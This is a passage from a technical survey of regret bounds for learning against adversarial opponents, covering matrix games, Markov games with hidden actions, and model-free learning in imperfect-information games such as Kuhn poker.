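Exp3 did best against nature because it adapts to exploit whatever the other side is doing, but this also makes it vulnerable. Against someone who plays scissors too often in rock-paper-scissors, Exp3 drifts towards always playing rock, and it loses heavily if the opponent then switches to paper.

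### Why Thompson sampling fails

Thompson sampling, which plays the equilibrium of a matrix drawn from the learner's beliefs, can lose forever against an informed opponent. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an example in which the learner knows three payoffs and thinks the fourth is equally likely to be 1 or −1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | −1 |

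Suppose the unknown payoff is really 1. The learner should then always play row 1, and the game's value is 0. But in half the rounds the learner draws the matrix with −1, whose equilibrium mixes the rows evenly, so it plays row 2 in a quarter of all rounds. If the opponent always plays column 2, the learner loses a point each time it plays row 2 and never sees the payoff in column 1. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses about 2,500 points.

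An optimistic learner assumes that the payoff is 1, always plays row 1 and loses nothing. If the payoff were really −1, the opponent could exploit the mistake only by playing column 1, which would reveal the true payoff. Thompson sampling lacks this protection because it is sometimes pessimistic, and a learner that is mistakenly pessimistic can lose points in cells where it learns nothing new.

### Getting the proportions right

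With slot machines whose odds never change, regret need only grow as log *T*, because a learner who has found the best machine can keep playing it. In a game, the learner also has to play the right rows in the right proportions. If the learner in the running game plays row 1 with probability 0.39 instead of 0.4, an opponent who always plays column 1 gains 0.03 a round. Estimates based on *t* rounds typically have errors of about 1/√*t*. If the opponent exploits such an error in every round, the losses add up to about √*T*.

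Maiti and colleagues prove that several standard methods can't avoid this, even in a fixed 2×2 game with large differences between its payoffs. These include playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix in every round and the optimistic method above. An opponent can stay near equilibrium for the first half of the rounds, so that the learner visits every cell often, and then switch to best replies. The learner's mix is slightly wrong at that point, and the learner corrects it too slowly.

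Their solution is to adjust the mix a little after every round, according to the column that the opponent has just played. Suppose the learner in the running game plays row 1 with probability 0.4 + *d*, where *d* is an error it does not know about. Against column 1, row 1 earns 3 points more than row 2, so after seeing column 1 the learner raises the probability by 3η, where η is a small step size. Against column 2, row 1 earns 2 points less, so it lowers the probability by 2η. Write *g* for the 3 or the −2. The learner's expected shortfall in a round is then −*gd*, and its next error is *d* + *ηg*. A little algebra gives

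shortfall = (*d*² − (next *d*)²) / (2η) + η*g*²/2

Adding up the shortfalls over many rounds cancels all the squared errors except the first and the last. If the learner starts with *d* = −0.01 and a step size of 0.0001, its total shortfall over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 points, whatever the opponent does. If it had left its mix at 0.39, its shortfall could have reached 300 points. When an opponent keeps playing the column that exploits an error, the learner's mix moves back towards equilibrium and then past it, where that column favours the learner.

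A real learner has to estimate the 3 and the −2 from noisy rewards, but this adds little to its loss once the estimates are good. Maiti and colleagues' learner updates its estimates each time the number of rounds doubles. It goes through about log *T* stages and loses about log *T* in each, so its total loss is of order log² *T*. They prove this for matrices of any size if the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round, but only for 2×2 games if it sees just the payoff of the cell it lands in.

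The result applies only to Nash regret. Even a learner that knows the matrix exactly can have ordinary regret of order √*T*, because it cannot predict what the opponent will do.

### When the opponent's actions are hidden

The small adjustments depend on seeing which column the opponent played. Ito and colleagues show that without this information, √*T* is unavoidable in some fixed games. Their example has a payoff of −1 in row 2, column 2, and 0 everywhere else. Each reward is either 1 or −1, so a payoff of 0 means the two are equally likely. The game's value is 0, because row 1 averages 0 whichever column the opponent plays.

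Suppose the opponent plays column 2 with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds. Row 2 is then worse than row 1 by 0.01 a round. Even after 5,000 plays of each row, the difference between their average rewards typically has an error of about 0.02, so the learner can't reliably tell which row is better. It also can't assume that row 1 is the safe one, because the two rows' payoffs might be swapped. If it plays each row half the time, it loses about 50 points, which is half of √*T*.

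If the learner can see which column the opponent plays, it needs to look only at the roughly one hundred rounds in which the opponent played column 2. In those rounds the bad row always earns −1 and the other row earns −1 only half the time, so about two dozen observations are enough to tell the rows apart. Maiti and colleagues prove that hiding the columns leads to √*T* losses even if the learner sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round.

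One way to get faster rates with hidden actions is to lower the benchmark. In February 2026, Ito and colleagues proposed comparing the learner's reward with the highest reward that playing a single row every time can guarantee. This benchmark is never higher than the game's value. It is useless in the running game because both rows have a worst case of −1, the lowest payoff in the matrix, so every learner meets it.

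But in some games the best strategy is a single row, and the benchmark then equals the value. Ito and colleagues prove that an algorithm related to Exp3 has Nash regret of order log *T*, even with hidden actions, if the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses one action and would lose by switching. The bound is inversely proportional to the product of the least the learner would lose by switching and the least the opponent would lose. They also show that no method can avoid this dependence when actions are hidden.

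If the learner can see the opponent's actions, it can instead play the row whose lowest upper estimate is highest. This also gives a log *T* bound, with a constant that depends on different gaps. Suppose row 1 pays 0 in column 1 and 0.01 in column 2, while row 2 pays −1 and 1. The bound for hidden actions contains a factor of 100 that the bound for visible actions lacks, because the opponent loses only 0.01 by switching from column 1 to column 2 against row 1. In other games, the bound for visible actions is larger.

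### An opponent who withholds columns

Most games need mixed strategies and have more than two actions a side. It remained unclear whether a learner in these games could do better than √*T* when it saw only one payoff a round. O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured that, in general, no method could achieve log *T* against every opponent, even with a constant that depended on the game. In September 2026, Yuheng Zhang proved a bound of order log² *T* for every finite matrix game, provided that the learner sees the opponent's actions. The bound doesn't quite refute the conjecture, but log² *T* is far closer to log *T* than to √*T* when *T* is large.

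The main difficulty is that the opponent decides which columns the learner can study. The opponent may avoid one column entirely and play another only once in a thousand rounds. The learner then knows some payoffs precisely and others hardly at all. In a 2×2 game the learner has only one probability to adjust, but in a larger game the adjustments affect one another, and an error about a rarely played column can spoil the other adjustments.

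Zhang's method, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, works with payoffs between −1 and 1 and repeats the following steps:

1. Fill in the matrix. Use the average reward for each cell with at least *h* visits, and the highest possible payoff, 1, for all the others.
2. Find the rows that optimal strategies for this matrix use, and the columns that hold those strategies down to the value. Choose a mix well inside the set of near-optimal strategies, so that there is room to adjust it.
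3. Compare the learner's payoffs against these columns, which should all be equal at an optimum. Start with the columns that the learner has sampled best, and skip any comparison that adds nothing new or might be due to noise. Allow larger adjustments where the estimates are less accurate.
4. Play this mix, and adjust it slightly after each round according to the column just played. Ignore any effect too small to distinguish from zero.
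5. Start again from step 1 whenever the number of visits to any cell reaches *h*, 2*h*, 4*h* and so on.

If the opponent withholds a column, its cells keep their assumed payoff of 1 and the learner doesn't prepare for it. This is safe as long as the opponent avoids the column, and each time the opponent plays it, the learner gains a visit to one of its cells. The learner can overrate each cell for at most *h* visits and lose at most 2 points a visit, so its total expected loss from overrating cells is at most 2*nmh*, where *h* grows only as log² *T*.

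A column with just over *h* visits is harder to handle because the learner relies on estimates that are still fairly inaccurate. If the opponent plays such a column often, its counts soon reach the next threshold and the learner rebuilds its model with better data. If the opponent instead favours some columns without triggering a rebuild, its play becomes lopsided, and the small adjustments earn the learner more than the game's value. Zhang proves that, in long enough runs, this surplus offsets all but about log *T* of the loss from estimation errors between one rebuild and the next. The number of rebuilds also grows as log *T*, so the total remaining loss grows as log² *T*.

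### What the constant conceals

Zhang's theorem states that Nash regret is at most *C*(*A*) · log²(e*T*), where *C*(*A*) is a finite number that depends on the matrix *A*. The theorem gives no formula for *C*(*A*), which may be very large.

In the running game, the method has barely started after 10,000 rounds. Because the game's length is unknown, the method plans runs of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 rounds and discards its data after each one. In the fifth run, a cell needs *h* = 4,982 visits before the learner uses its average reward. By round 10,000 this run has lasted 9,722 rounds, so at most one of the four cells can have reached that number. Until one does, every cell in the learner's matrix has a payoff of 1, and the learner plays both rows equally often.

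Suppose the opponent always plays column 2. The two cells in that column get about 4,861 visits each, so at round 10,000 the learner is almost certainly still playing an even mix. It has lost 0.2 points a round, or 2,000 in all. Exp3's expected shortfall is at most 929, even though it has a worse rate and less information.

The bound with the faster rate eventually becomes the smaller one, but this may take a very long time. In a 2×2 game, the term 2*nmh* alone is larger than Exp3's whole bound until about 500 million rounds. These bounds are upper limits, and the method's actual losses may be much smaller, but a cautious learner can rely only on the bounds.

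Maiti and colleagues prove a more explicit bound for 2×2 games. Let Δ be the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column, on a scale from −1 to 1. Apart from two unspecified constants, the bound is log *T*/Δ³ + log² *T*/Δ². If Δ is 0.1 and both constants are 1, the bound is about 17,700 points after 10,000 rounds, in which no learner could lose more than 20,000. Their bound for larger matrices can also grow exponentially with the number of rows in the equilibrium mix, although they did not see this growth in experiments with up to 100 rows.

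The √*T* limit that Auer and colleagues prove for slot machines also applies to matrix games, because a matrix with only one column is an ordinary slot-machine problem. Fast rates for individual games are consistent with this limit because, like the earlier limit on certificates, it describes the hardest game for each number of rounds.

A learner deciding whether it can risk playing can calculate Exp3's bound before the first round from the number of rows, the number of rounds and the payoff range, but it can't calculate a bound that depends on *C*(*A*) or Δ without knowing the matrix it is trying to learn. A method with both guarantees would give it a known limit on its early losses and a much smaller shortfall in the long run. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether any method can combine log² *T* Nash regret with ordinary regret of order √*T*.

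## Games with many states and an opponent whose moves are hidden

Unlike a repeated matrix game, a war game or a market changes as people play it. The usual model is a Markov game. At each step the game is in one of several states, each with its own payoff matrix. The state and both players' actions determine the learner's reward and the next state, which often also depends on chance.

In a matrix game, the opponent can keep the learner from seeing a column, but the learner can always try any of its rows. In a Markov game, the opponent may be able to keep the learner out of a whole state. Suppose the learner is at a border, where it can wait, which always earns 0.3, or advance. If the opponent blocks the advance, the learner earns 0 and stays where it is. Otherwise it reaches a second state, where it might earn as much as 1 per step. If the learner sets aside time for exploration and the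 opponent blocks every advance, the learner earns no reward during that time and learns nothing about the second state.

### An imagined state with the best possible reward

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe a method that avoids this trap because it never decides whether to explore. R-max always plays the best strategy for an optimistic model:

1. Make an entry for every combination of a state, an action of the learner and an action of the opponent. At first, every entry pays the highest possible reward and leads to an imagined state that pays the same reward forever.
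2. Find the strategy that guarantees the most in this model over the next *T* steps, and play it.
3. After each step, record the reward and the next state under the entry for the two actions played.
4. When an entry has enough records, replace its imagined contents with the observed reward and the observed frequencies of the next states. Then return to step 2.

At the border, the learner first tries both actions because the model assigns each a reward of 1. If the opponent always blocks, the learner soon has enough records to know that a blocked advance gives a reward of 0 and waiting gives 0.3, so it waits. It may never find out what the second state contains, but it loses nothing as a result, because an opponent who can always block can keep any learner from getting more than 0.3.

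As with the optimistic method for matrix games, the learner's strategy guarantees at least the real game's value when played in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the known entries are accurate, the model and the real game can differ only when play reaches an unknown entry. A learner whose expected average reward over *T* steps is 0.1 below the value therefore has at least a one in ten chance of reaching an unknown entry during those steps. The number of entries is finite and each needs a limited number of records to become known, so the opponent cannot keep causing such losses indefinitely.

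Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the learner's average reward almost certainly comes close to the safety level after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and in *T*. *T* is the time a good strategy needs before its average reward is reliably close to its long-run level. But the polynomial is large. With ten states, two actions per player, *T* = 20 and an error setting of 0.1, the formula requires about 512 billion records for each of the 40 entries. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that such a guarantee is unlikely to be useful in practical environments, which tend to have very many states.

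R-max also requires observing the opponent's action after every step, because otherwise a record can't be matched to its entry. Its benchmark is the value from the worst starting state, so its guarantee is weak in a game where one wrong move can leave the player permanently in a bad position.

### Telling hidden actions apart by how often they occur

If the opponent's actions are hidden, the learner could treat each complete plan as a slot machine and use Exp3. But with 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million plans. Kuminov and Tennenholtz tried several ways of reducing a game with many states to a single-state problem, and in all of them the learning time was exponential in the number of states.

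They instead infer the opponent's actions from the rewards. Suppose that in the running 2×2 game the learner has seen rewards of 2 and −1 in row 1, and −1 and 1 in row 2. The two rewards in each row must come from different columns, but the learner doesn't know how to match them across rows. If the 2 shares a column with the −1 in row 2, this is the familiar game with a value of 0.2. If the 2 shares a column with the 1, the other column gives −1 in both rows and the value is −1.

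To find out, the learner occasionally picks a step at random, plays a random action there and counts how often each reward occurs. The opponent can't predict these tests, so its columns appear in about the same proportions in every row's samples. If the opponent plays column 1 in 70% of rounds, about 70% of the samples from row 1 will be 2, and about 70% of those from row 2 will be −1. The learner can then conclude that the 2 and the −1 belong to the same column.

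An opponent can prevent this by playing both columns equally often, but then the learner doesn't need to match the rewards. It treats the two columns as a single column whose reward in each row is the average of the two, which is 0.5 for row 1 and 0 for row 2, and always plays row 1. Against an even mix this earns 0.5 on average, which is more than the value. If the opponent responds by playing column 2 more often, the counts become unequal and the learner can use them to identify the columns.

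The learner separates the columns when their counts differ by more than a threshold, which grows as the three-quarter power of the number of plays. Ignoring constants, the threshold is 10% of 10,000 plays but 1% of 100 million. An opponent who keeps the difference below the threshold for a long time therefore plays the columns almost equally often, so the averages are nearly right.

Kuminov and Tennenholtz prove that the average reward, including the learning period, almost certainly reaches at least 1 − ε times the safety level after a polynomial number of rounds. The proof assumes that:

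- the learner always recognises the current state
- for any state and action of the learner, each action of the opponent gives a different reward
- the current state and the two actions fully determine the next state, with no element of chance
- all rewards except the reset action's are positive, and the learner knows the highest possible one
- the learner knows how many states there are and how many actions each player has
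- the learner can reset the game, and its benchmark is the best strategy that plays for *T* steps and then resets.

The second and third assumptions exclude a lot of realistic games. In a war game, many different enemy moves may leave the score unchanged for a while, and the outcome of an attack often depends on chance.

### Why the best response in hindsight is out of reach

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, drop both of these assumptions. The learner plays a game of *H* steps *K* times, and each playthrough starts afresh. The learner sees the states and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. Even after infinitely many playthroughs, it can't work out how the next state depends on the two players' actions.

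They first prove that the learner may need a number of playthroughs exponential in *H* to keep its ordinary regret low, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best single strategy in hindsight. Their example works like a combination lock, in which a secret code of *H* bits determines the right action at every step. The learner receives the high reward only if it gets every step right. At each step there are two states, one on the winning path and one off it. The opponent chooses at random in each playthrough which is which, so the learner can't tell from the states whether its actions so far were right. The only useful information is the reward at the end. With 30 steps there are about a billion codes, and the learner can do little better than try them one at a time.

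A strategy that used the right code would have won every playthrough, so the learner's regret is very large. But the opponent in this example could have withheld the high reward, so the value of the game is low and the learner's Nash regret is not large.

A game can still be hard to learn when the learner sees the opponent's actions. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) considers an opponent who picks one of *H* strategies at random before each playthrough. The learner sees every action but not which strategy produced it. To the learner, the opponent's choice is a hidden condition that changes how the whole game responds, and learning to act well under such a condition can also take exponentially many playthroughs.

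The learner does better if the opponent reveals its complete strategy at the end of each playthrough, but the result then depends on how demanding the benchmark is:

| Benchmark | What the learner finds out about the opponent | Regret after *K* playthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed strategy that looks only at the current state and step | Nothing, or only its actions | Can be proportional to *K* until *K* is exponential in *H* |
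| The same | Its whole strategy | About √*K* |
| Best fixed strategy that may also use earlier moves in the playthrough | Its whole strategy, chosen from a small set | About √*K* |
| The same | Its whole strategy, chosen from a very large set | Can be proportional to *K* until *K* is exponential in *H* |

The benchmark looks unreasonable in the game behind the last row. The game has one state, and the learner scores a point if its final action in a playthrough matches the opponent's. In every playthrough, the opponent chooses each action by a fair coin flip between two options, so no learner can expect to match more than half of the time. But with 30 steps and 1,000 playthroughs, the opponent almost certainly never repeats its first 29 actions, so a strategy chosen in hindsight can use those actions to identify the final one. That strategy scores 1,000 points, against the learner's expected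 500.

The √*K* results also don't account for computing time. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve low regret in general, even if the learner knows the game, knows the opponent's short list of strategies and finds out afterwards which one the opponent used. This holds unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which hardly anyone expects.

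### When the adversary can act at only a few steps

In some systems an adversary can interfere only at certain points, such as one vulnerable router in a communication network. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies games where an adversary controls the move to the next state at Λ of the *H* steps, while fixed but unknown probabilities determine the other moves. The rewards at every step may change arbitrarily between playthroughs.

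The regret against the best fixed strategy is then exponential in Λ instead of *H*. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the benchmark looks only at the current state and step, the bound is about

*H* × √(*K* × *S*³ × *A*^(Λ+1))

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. With five actions and two vulnerable steps, the last factor under the square root is 125. An exponent of 30 would make it about 10²¹.

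The method tracks the learner's probability of reaching each state, given what happened at the vulnerable steps along the way. These probabilities are the same in every playthrough, however the adversary behaves, so the learner can estimate them from experience. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, it can run one copy of the method for every possible set of steps and use Exp3 to choose among the copies. Two vulnerable steps out of 30 would require 435 copies. This version has regret of order *K*^(2/3), which Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt is the best possible.

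### Aiming for the value of the game

If the opponent can interfere at every step, the game's value is a more realistic benchmark. Tian and colleagues' method, a form of V-learning, has Nash regret of order *K*^(2/3) against any opponent. In each state, a separate copy of a procedure similar to Exp3 chooses the learner's action. After each step, the copy that chose the action receives the immediate reward plus an estimate of how much more reward the learner can get from the next state. The estimates include a bonus for states the learner has rarely visited. The method doesn't use the opponent's actions, so they can stay hidden.

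The estimates are averages over past playthroughs, so they can become inaccurate if the opponent changes strategy. Tian and colleagues therefore give recent playthroughs more weight, controlled by a number *G*. A larger *G* makes the estimates adapt faster but also makes them noisier. Apart from factors for the size of the game, their bound is √(*GK*) + *K*/*G*. An earlier version designed for self-play used *G* = 1, which makes the second term proportional to *K* and the guarantee useless here. With *G* = *K*^(1/3), both terms are of order *K*^(2/3).

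The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, which matters a great deal when there are several opponents. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the learner can treat them as one opponent without increasing the bound. Tian and colleagues note that this improves on earlier methods even when the opponents' actions are visible.

The guarantee can still take a long time to become useful. In a game of ten steps, with ten states at each step, five actions and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the most anyone could earn in a playthrough is 10 points. After a million playthroughs, the bound allows a shortfall of about 3.7 points per playthrough, ignoring constants and logarithms.

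### A benchmark that rises against a predictable opponent

In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (February 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues proposed empirical Nash-value regret, a stricter measure that also counts some of the gains a learner misses against a weak opponent. Its benchmark is the value of a game in which the opponent, at each state, may use only the action probabilities it used there in one of the *K* playthroughs. They compute this value backwards from the last step, like the ordinary value.

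In the running matrix game, the benchmark depends on the opponent's play over 1,000 rounds as follows. All figures are averages per round.

| Opponent's play | Value of the game | Empirical value | Best single row in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 every time | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Column 1 for 500 rounds, then an even mix | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Column 1 for 999 rounds, then column 2 once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.997 |

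The new measure is never lower than Nash regret, and it equals ordinary regret against an opponent who never changes. But as the last row of the table shows, a single round of column 2 lowers the benchmark to the value of the game. A learner can therefore score well on this measure and still miss almost everything it could have won from an opponent who is predictable 99.9% of the time.

Liu, Luo and colleagues also give a version of V-learning that adapts to how much the opponent changes. The procedure at each state restarts from time to time. A second procedure monitors the learner's shortfall and restarts everything if it exceeds what an opponent with a fixed strategy could have caused. The regret is of order √*K* if the opponent never changes strategy, and √(*LK*) if it changes *L* − 1 times. With a million playthroughs and nine changes, √(*LK*) is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for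 *K*^(2/3). If the opponent changes constantly, the bound returns to *K*^(2/3), and nobody knew at the time whether this was the best possible.

### How a running average hides a sudden change

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the same four researchers, explains where the *K*^(2/3) comes from and how to avoid it. It considers a game of two steps in which every playthrough reaches the same second state, where the learner has only one action. Suppose the reward in that state is 0 for the first 900 of 1,000 playthroughs, and then the opponent changes strategy and the reward is −1 for the last 100. The learner estimates the state's value by averaging all the rewards it has received there.

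| Playthrough | Running average | Real total since the change | Total according to the running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | −0.001 | −1 | −0.001 |
| 910 | −0.011 | −10 | −0.06 |
| 950 | −0.053 | −50 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −100 | −5.2 |

Even at the end, the average is only −0.1, because it includes 900 good playthroughs and only 100 bad ones. Over the last 100 playthroughs, the losses reported to the procedure that chooses the first action total about 5.2 points, while the real loss is 100. The procedure's guarantee applies only to the rewards reported to it, so it doesn't cover the unreported loss of about 95 points.

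The learner could use only the most recent *W* playthroughs, but its estimates would then be noisier. Over *K* playthroughs, it loses roughly *W* points by adapting slowly and *K*/√*W* by repeatedly relearning. If *K* is 1,000, the total loss is about 326 when *W* is 10, 200 when it is 100, and 1,032 when it is 1,000. The loss is smallest when *W* is about *K*^(2/3), and is then also of order *K*^(2/3). Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that their February method can't avoid a loss of this order if it restarts on a fixed schedule, even against an opponent who changes strategy only once.

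### A √*K* guarantee against any opponent

Their new method has empirical Nash-value regret of order √*K* against every opponent, including one who knows the learner's strategy before each playthrough. They developed parts of the algorithm and the proof with OpenAI's GPT-6. Apart from logarithms, the bound is

*H*^(3/2) × *S* × √(*AK*)

where *S* now counts the states at all steps together.

The learner considers a huge collection of tables instead of keeping one running estimate for each state. Each table predicts how much the learner can still earn from every state after the first step, and has its own action probabilities, which the learner improves over time. The learner gives every table a weight and, after each playthrough, checks the tables against what happened. If a table predicted more for a state than the reward received there plus its own prediction for the next state, that counts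 against the table.

This still leaves the problem from the lag example, where a loss at the second step was never fully passed back to the first. To address it, the learner weights the tables differently at each state when it chooses an action. If it relied entirely on the table with the highest prediction for the current state, that prediction would be at least as high as the one used at the previous step. Losses could then no longer be hidden between steps, because any shortfall would count against one of the tables. But the table with the highest prediction may have very little weight overall, which would make learning from it noisy. The learner therefore spreads its choice over several tables, with weights that minimise the sum of hidden losses and noise under the opponent's worst possible behaviour. The proof shows that this sum is small enough for a total of order √*K*.

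*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) had already obtained a √*K* bound for a related problem, but with a lower benchmark. The adversary there may respond to the learner's action in the current step, and the benchmark is the value of the game under those rules. In the running matrix game, that value is −1 instead of 0.2, so a learner would meet the benchmark even if it lost a point in every round.

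Neither of these √*K* methods is practical yet. For a game of five steps with two states at each and 1,000 playthroughs, Liu, Luo and colleagues' method needs about 6 × 10²⁶ tables, far more than any computer can store. In the game with ten steps, ten states at each step and five actions, the bound is also larger than Tian and colleagues' older bound until about 50 million playthroughs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tian and colleagues' method needs only one estimate for each state and one number for each action in that state, so it can run on ordinary hardware. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time method can reach √*K* when the opponent's actions are hidden.

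## Learning hidden-information games from one's own playthroughs

Unlike in a Markov game, a learner playing poker doesn't know the full state of the game, because it can't see the opponent's cards. When a hand ends with a fold, the learner may know only its own cards, the bets and how much it won or lost. It can still learn to play well from this information, without building a model of the deck or the opponent.

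### What one hand reveals about every strategy

Kuhn poker is small enough to follow by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Either player may then bet one more chip, and the other must match it or fold. The first player has six information sets: one for each card at the start, and one for each card after passing and facing a bet. Each offers two actions, so the player has 12 in all.

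Suppose the learner holds the queen and passes, the opponent bets, and the learner calls and loses to the king. It loses two chips, the worst possible result. On a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, it has missed 1 point. Suppose also that its strategy with a queen was to pass with probability 0.2 and then call a bet with probability 0.5, so the chance of making both choices was 0.1. The learner uses importance weighting, as Exp3 does. It divides the missed point by 0.1 and records 10 points against the sequence "pass, then call with a queen", and 0 against the sequences it didn't play.

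Suppose this opponent always bets with a king and never with another card. The learner has a queen against a king in one hand out of six, and makes these two choices in a tenth of those hands. It therefore records 10 points once in 60 hands, an average of 1/6 of a point per hand. This equals what it would miss per hand in this situation if it always passed and called with a queen. The learner doesn't need to know the odds of the deal or the opponent's strategy, because both are reflected in how often the situation comes up.

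The same hand also gives an estimate for strategies the learner did not use. A strategy that would have made these two choices with probability 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. This works because of perfect recall, the assumption that players never forget what they have seen and done. Only one sequence of the learner's own moves then leads to each information set, and the expected reward of any strategy is a sum of terms like this one.

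### Sequences that hardly ever occur

These estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off. If a sequence contains ten choices, each with probability 0.1, the learner plays it at most once in ten billion playthroughs. One bad result produces an estimate of ten billion missed points, and in nearly every other playthrough the estimate is 0.

Farina and Sandholm (2021) point out in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* that if a learner explores by playing at random a small fraction of the time at every decision, its probability of reaching some endings still shrinks exponentially with the length of the game. Suppose the learner can stop or continue at each of 30 successive decisions. The game has only 31 endings, but a learner that chooses either option with equal probability at every decision reaches the last ending about once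 in a billion playthroughs.

Farina and Sandholm's learner explores by choosing each action with probability proportional to the number of endings below it. In the example, it continues with probability 30/31 at the first decision, 29/30 at the second, and so on, which gives every ending a probability of 1/31. Without access to the tree, a learner can use rough estimates of these counts or choose evenly among the actions, but the guarantee is then much weaker in lopsided trees like this one.

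In one version of the method, the learner decides at random before each playthrough whether to explore throughout it or follow the strategy it has learned so far. The probability of exploring falls as *t*^(−1/4) after *t* playthroughs. With high probability, the learner's regret after *T* playthroughs is of order *T*^(3/4). Exploration and the remaining noise in the estimates each contribute about that much. Over 10,000 playthroughs, the learner would explore in roughly 1,330 of them, which is a lot if each one costs money.

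The guarantee holds against any opponent, even one who can change the payoffs between playthroughs. The learner can discover the game tree as it plays, though it may never see some parts because the opponent can keep it from reaching them. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, the method clearly outperformed earlier model-free methods that lack such a guarantee.

Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm (2021), in *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games*, assume that the learner sees even less. It knows its own tree, but after each playthrough it learns only its total reward, not which path the game took. Their method has regret of order √*T* against any opponent, but this bound holds only in expectation.

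That qualification matters because regret can be zero in expectation but positive in every run. Suppose a learner earns 0.5 in every playthrough. In half of all runs, strategy A would have earned 1 in every playthrough and strategy B nothing, and in the other half the payoffs are reversed. The learner's expected regret against each strategy is 0, but in every run one of them would have earned twice as much. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the average regrets of two copies of their method playing each other might not fall to zero. If they don't, the copies aren't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

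### Exploring without extra random moves

Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall*, control the noise by changing the estimate instead of the learner's play. Their algorithm, IXOMD, uses

estimate = (missed reward) / (the learner's probability of its own moves + γ)

where γ is a small positive number. If γ is 0.01, no estimate for a single missed point can exceed 100. For the queen hand, the estimate falls only from 10 to about 9.1. For a sequence with probability 0.001, it falls from 1,000 to 91. The learner therefore underestimates what it misses, mostly in sequences that it rarely plays. This makes it a little too optimistic about those sequences, so it goes on trying them. The technique is known as implicit exploration.

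After each playthrough, IXOMD lowers the probabilities of the actions it took and raises those of the alternatives, with larger changes when the estimated loss is larger. It changes its strategy only at the information sets it has just visited, so each update is fast even in a large game. It requires a list of the legal actions at each information set it reaches, but not the rest of the game tree.

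With high probability, IXOMD's regret after *T* games is of order *X*√(*AT*) against any opponent, where *X* is the number of the learner's information sets and *A* is the number of actions at each. The learner never needs to see the opponent's moves or cards.

This is consistent with the combination-lock game, in which Tian and colleagues proved that hidden actions can make low regret exponentially hard, because *X*, the number of information sets, is very large in that game. A learner with perfect recall has a separate information set for every history it can observe. The lock has only two states at each of its 30 steps, but such a learner has more than 10¹⁷ information sets in it.

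### Giving large subtrees more weight

IXOMD uses the same γ everywhere, whether an action leads to one later information set or to a thousand. Bai and colleagues correct this with a balanced exploration strategy, which chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets below it at a given depth. Their algorithm, Balanced OMD, uses the strategy's probabilities to set how much it adds to the denominator of each estimate and how quickly it adjusts play at each information set, but it never plays the strategy itself. This reduces the number of playthroughs needed to learn an equilibrium by a factor of about *X*, ignoring factors for the length of the game, but the learner has to know the shape of its own tree beforehand.

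Bai and colleagues also give a balanced version of CFR, but its guarantee is unsuitable for live play. In every round, the algorithm plays one exploratory game for each depth of the tree while the opponent keeps its strategy fixed. The regret bound applies to the strategy the algorithm is developing, not to the ones it plays in those games. A learner playing for money could therefore lose money in the exploratory games, and the bound doesn't limit those losses.

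*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) improves the balanced approach with two algorithms. Balanced FTRL must be given the game tree but depends less on the length of the game. Adaptive FTRL doesn't need the tree. It uses the playthroughs so far to estimate how often chance and the opponent allow the learner to reach each information set, and sets γ and the speed of learning there accordingly.

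In the table, *H* is the number of decisions in a playthrough, and *Y* and *B* are the opponent's equivalents of *X* and *A*. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Needs the tree? | Regret against any opponent | Playthroughs for an equilibrium gap of ε if both sides run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farina and Sandholm | No | *T*^(3/4), times a constant for the tree | Order 1/ε⁴ |
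| Farina and colleagues | Yes | √*T*, in expectation only | No guarantee |
| IXOMD | No | *X*√(*AT*) | (*X*²*A* + *Y*²*B*)/ε² |
| Balanced OMD | Yes | √(*H*³*XAT*) | *H*³(*XA* + *YB*)/ε² |
| Balanced CFR | Yes | None for the strategies it plays | *H*⁴(*XA* + *YB*)/ε² |
| Balanced FTRL | Yes | √(*HXAT*) | *H*(*XA* + *YB*)/ε² |
| Adaptive FTRL | No | *H*√(*XAT*) | *H*²(*XA* + *YB*)/ε² |

No method can do much better in the worst case. Bai and colleagues prove that some games require on the order of (*XA* + *YB*)/ε² playthroughs. In their example, the learner makes a sequence of *H* choices and receives a reward that depends on the whole sequence. This is equivalent to choosing among *A*^*H* slot machines, each of which the learner has to try many times. Fiegel and colleagues show that the extra factor of *H* in Balanced FTRL's bound is also unavoidable if the number of actions can differ between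 information sets.

### A valid bound that arrives too late

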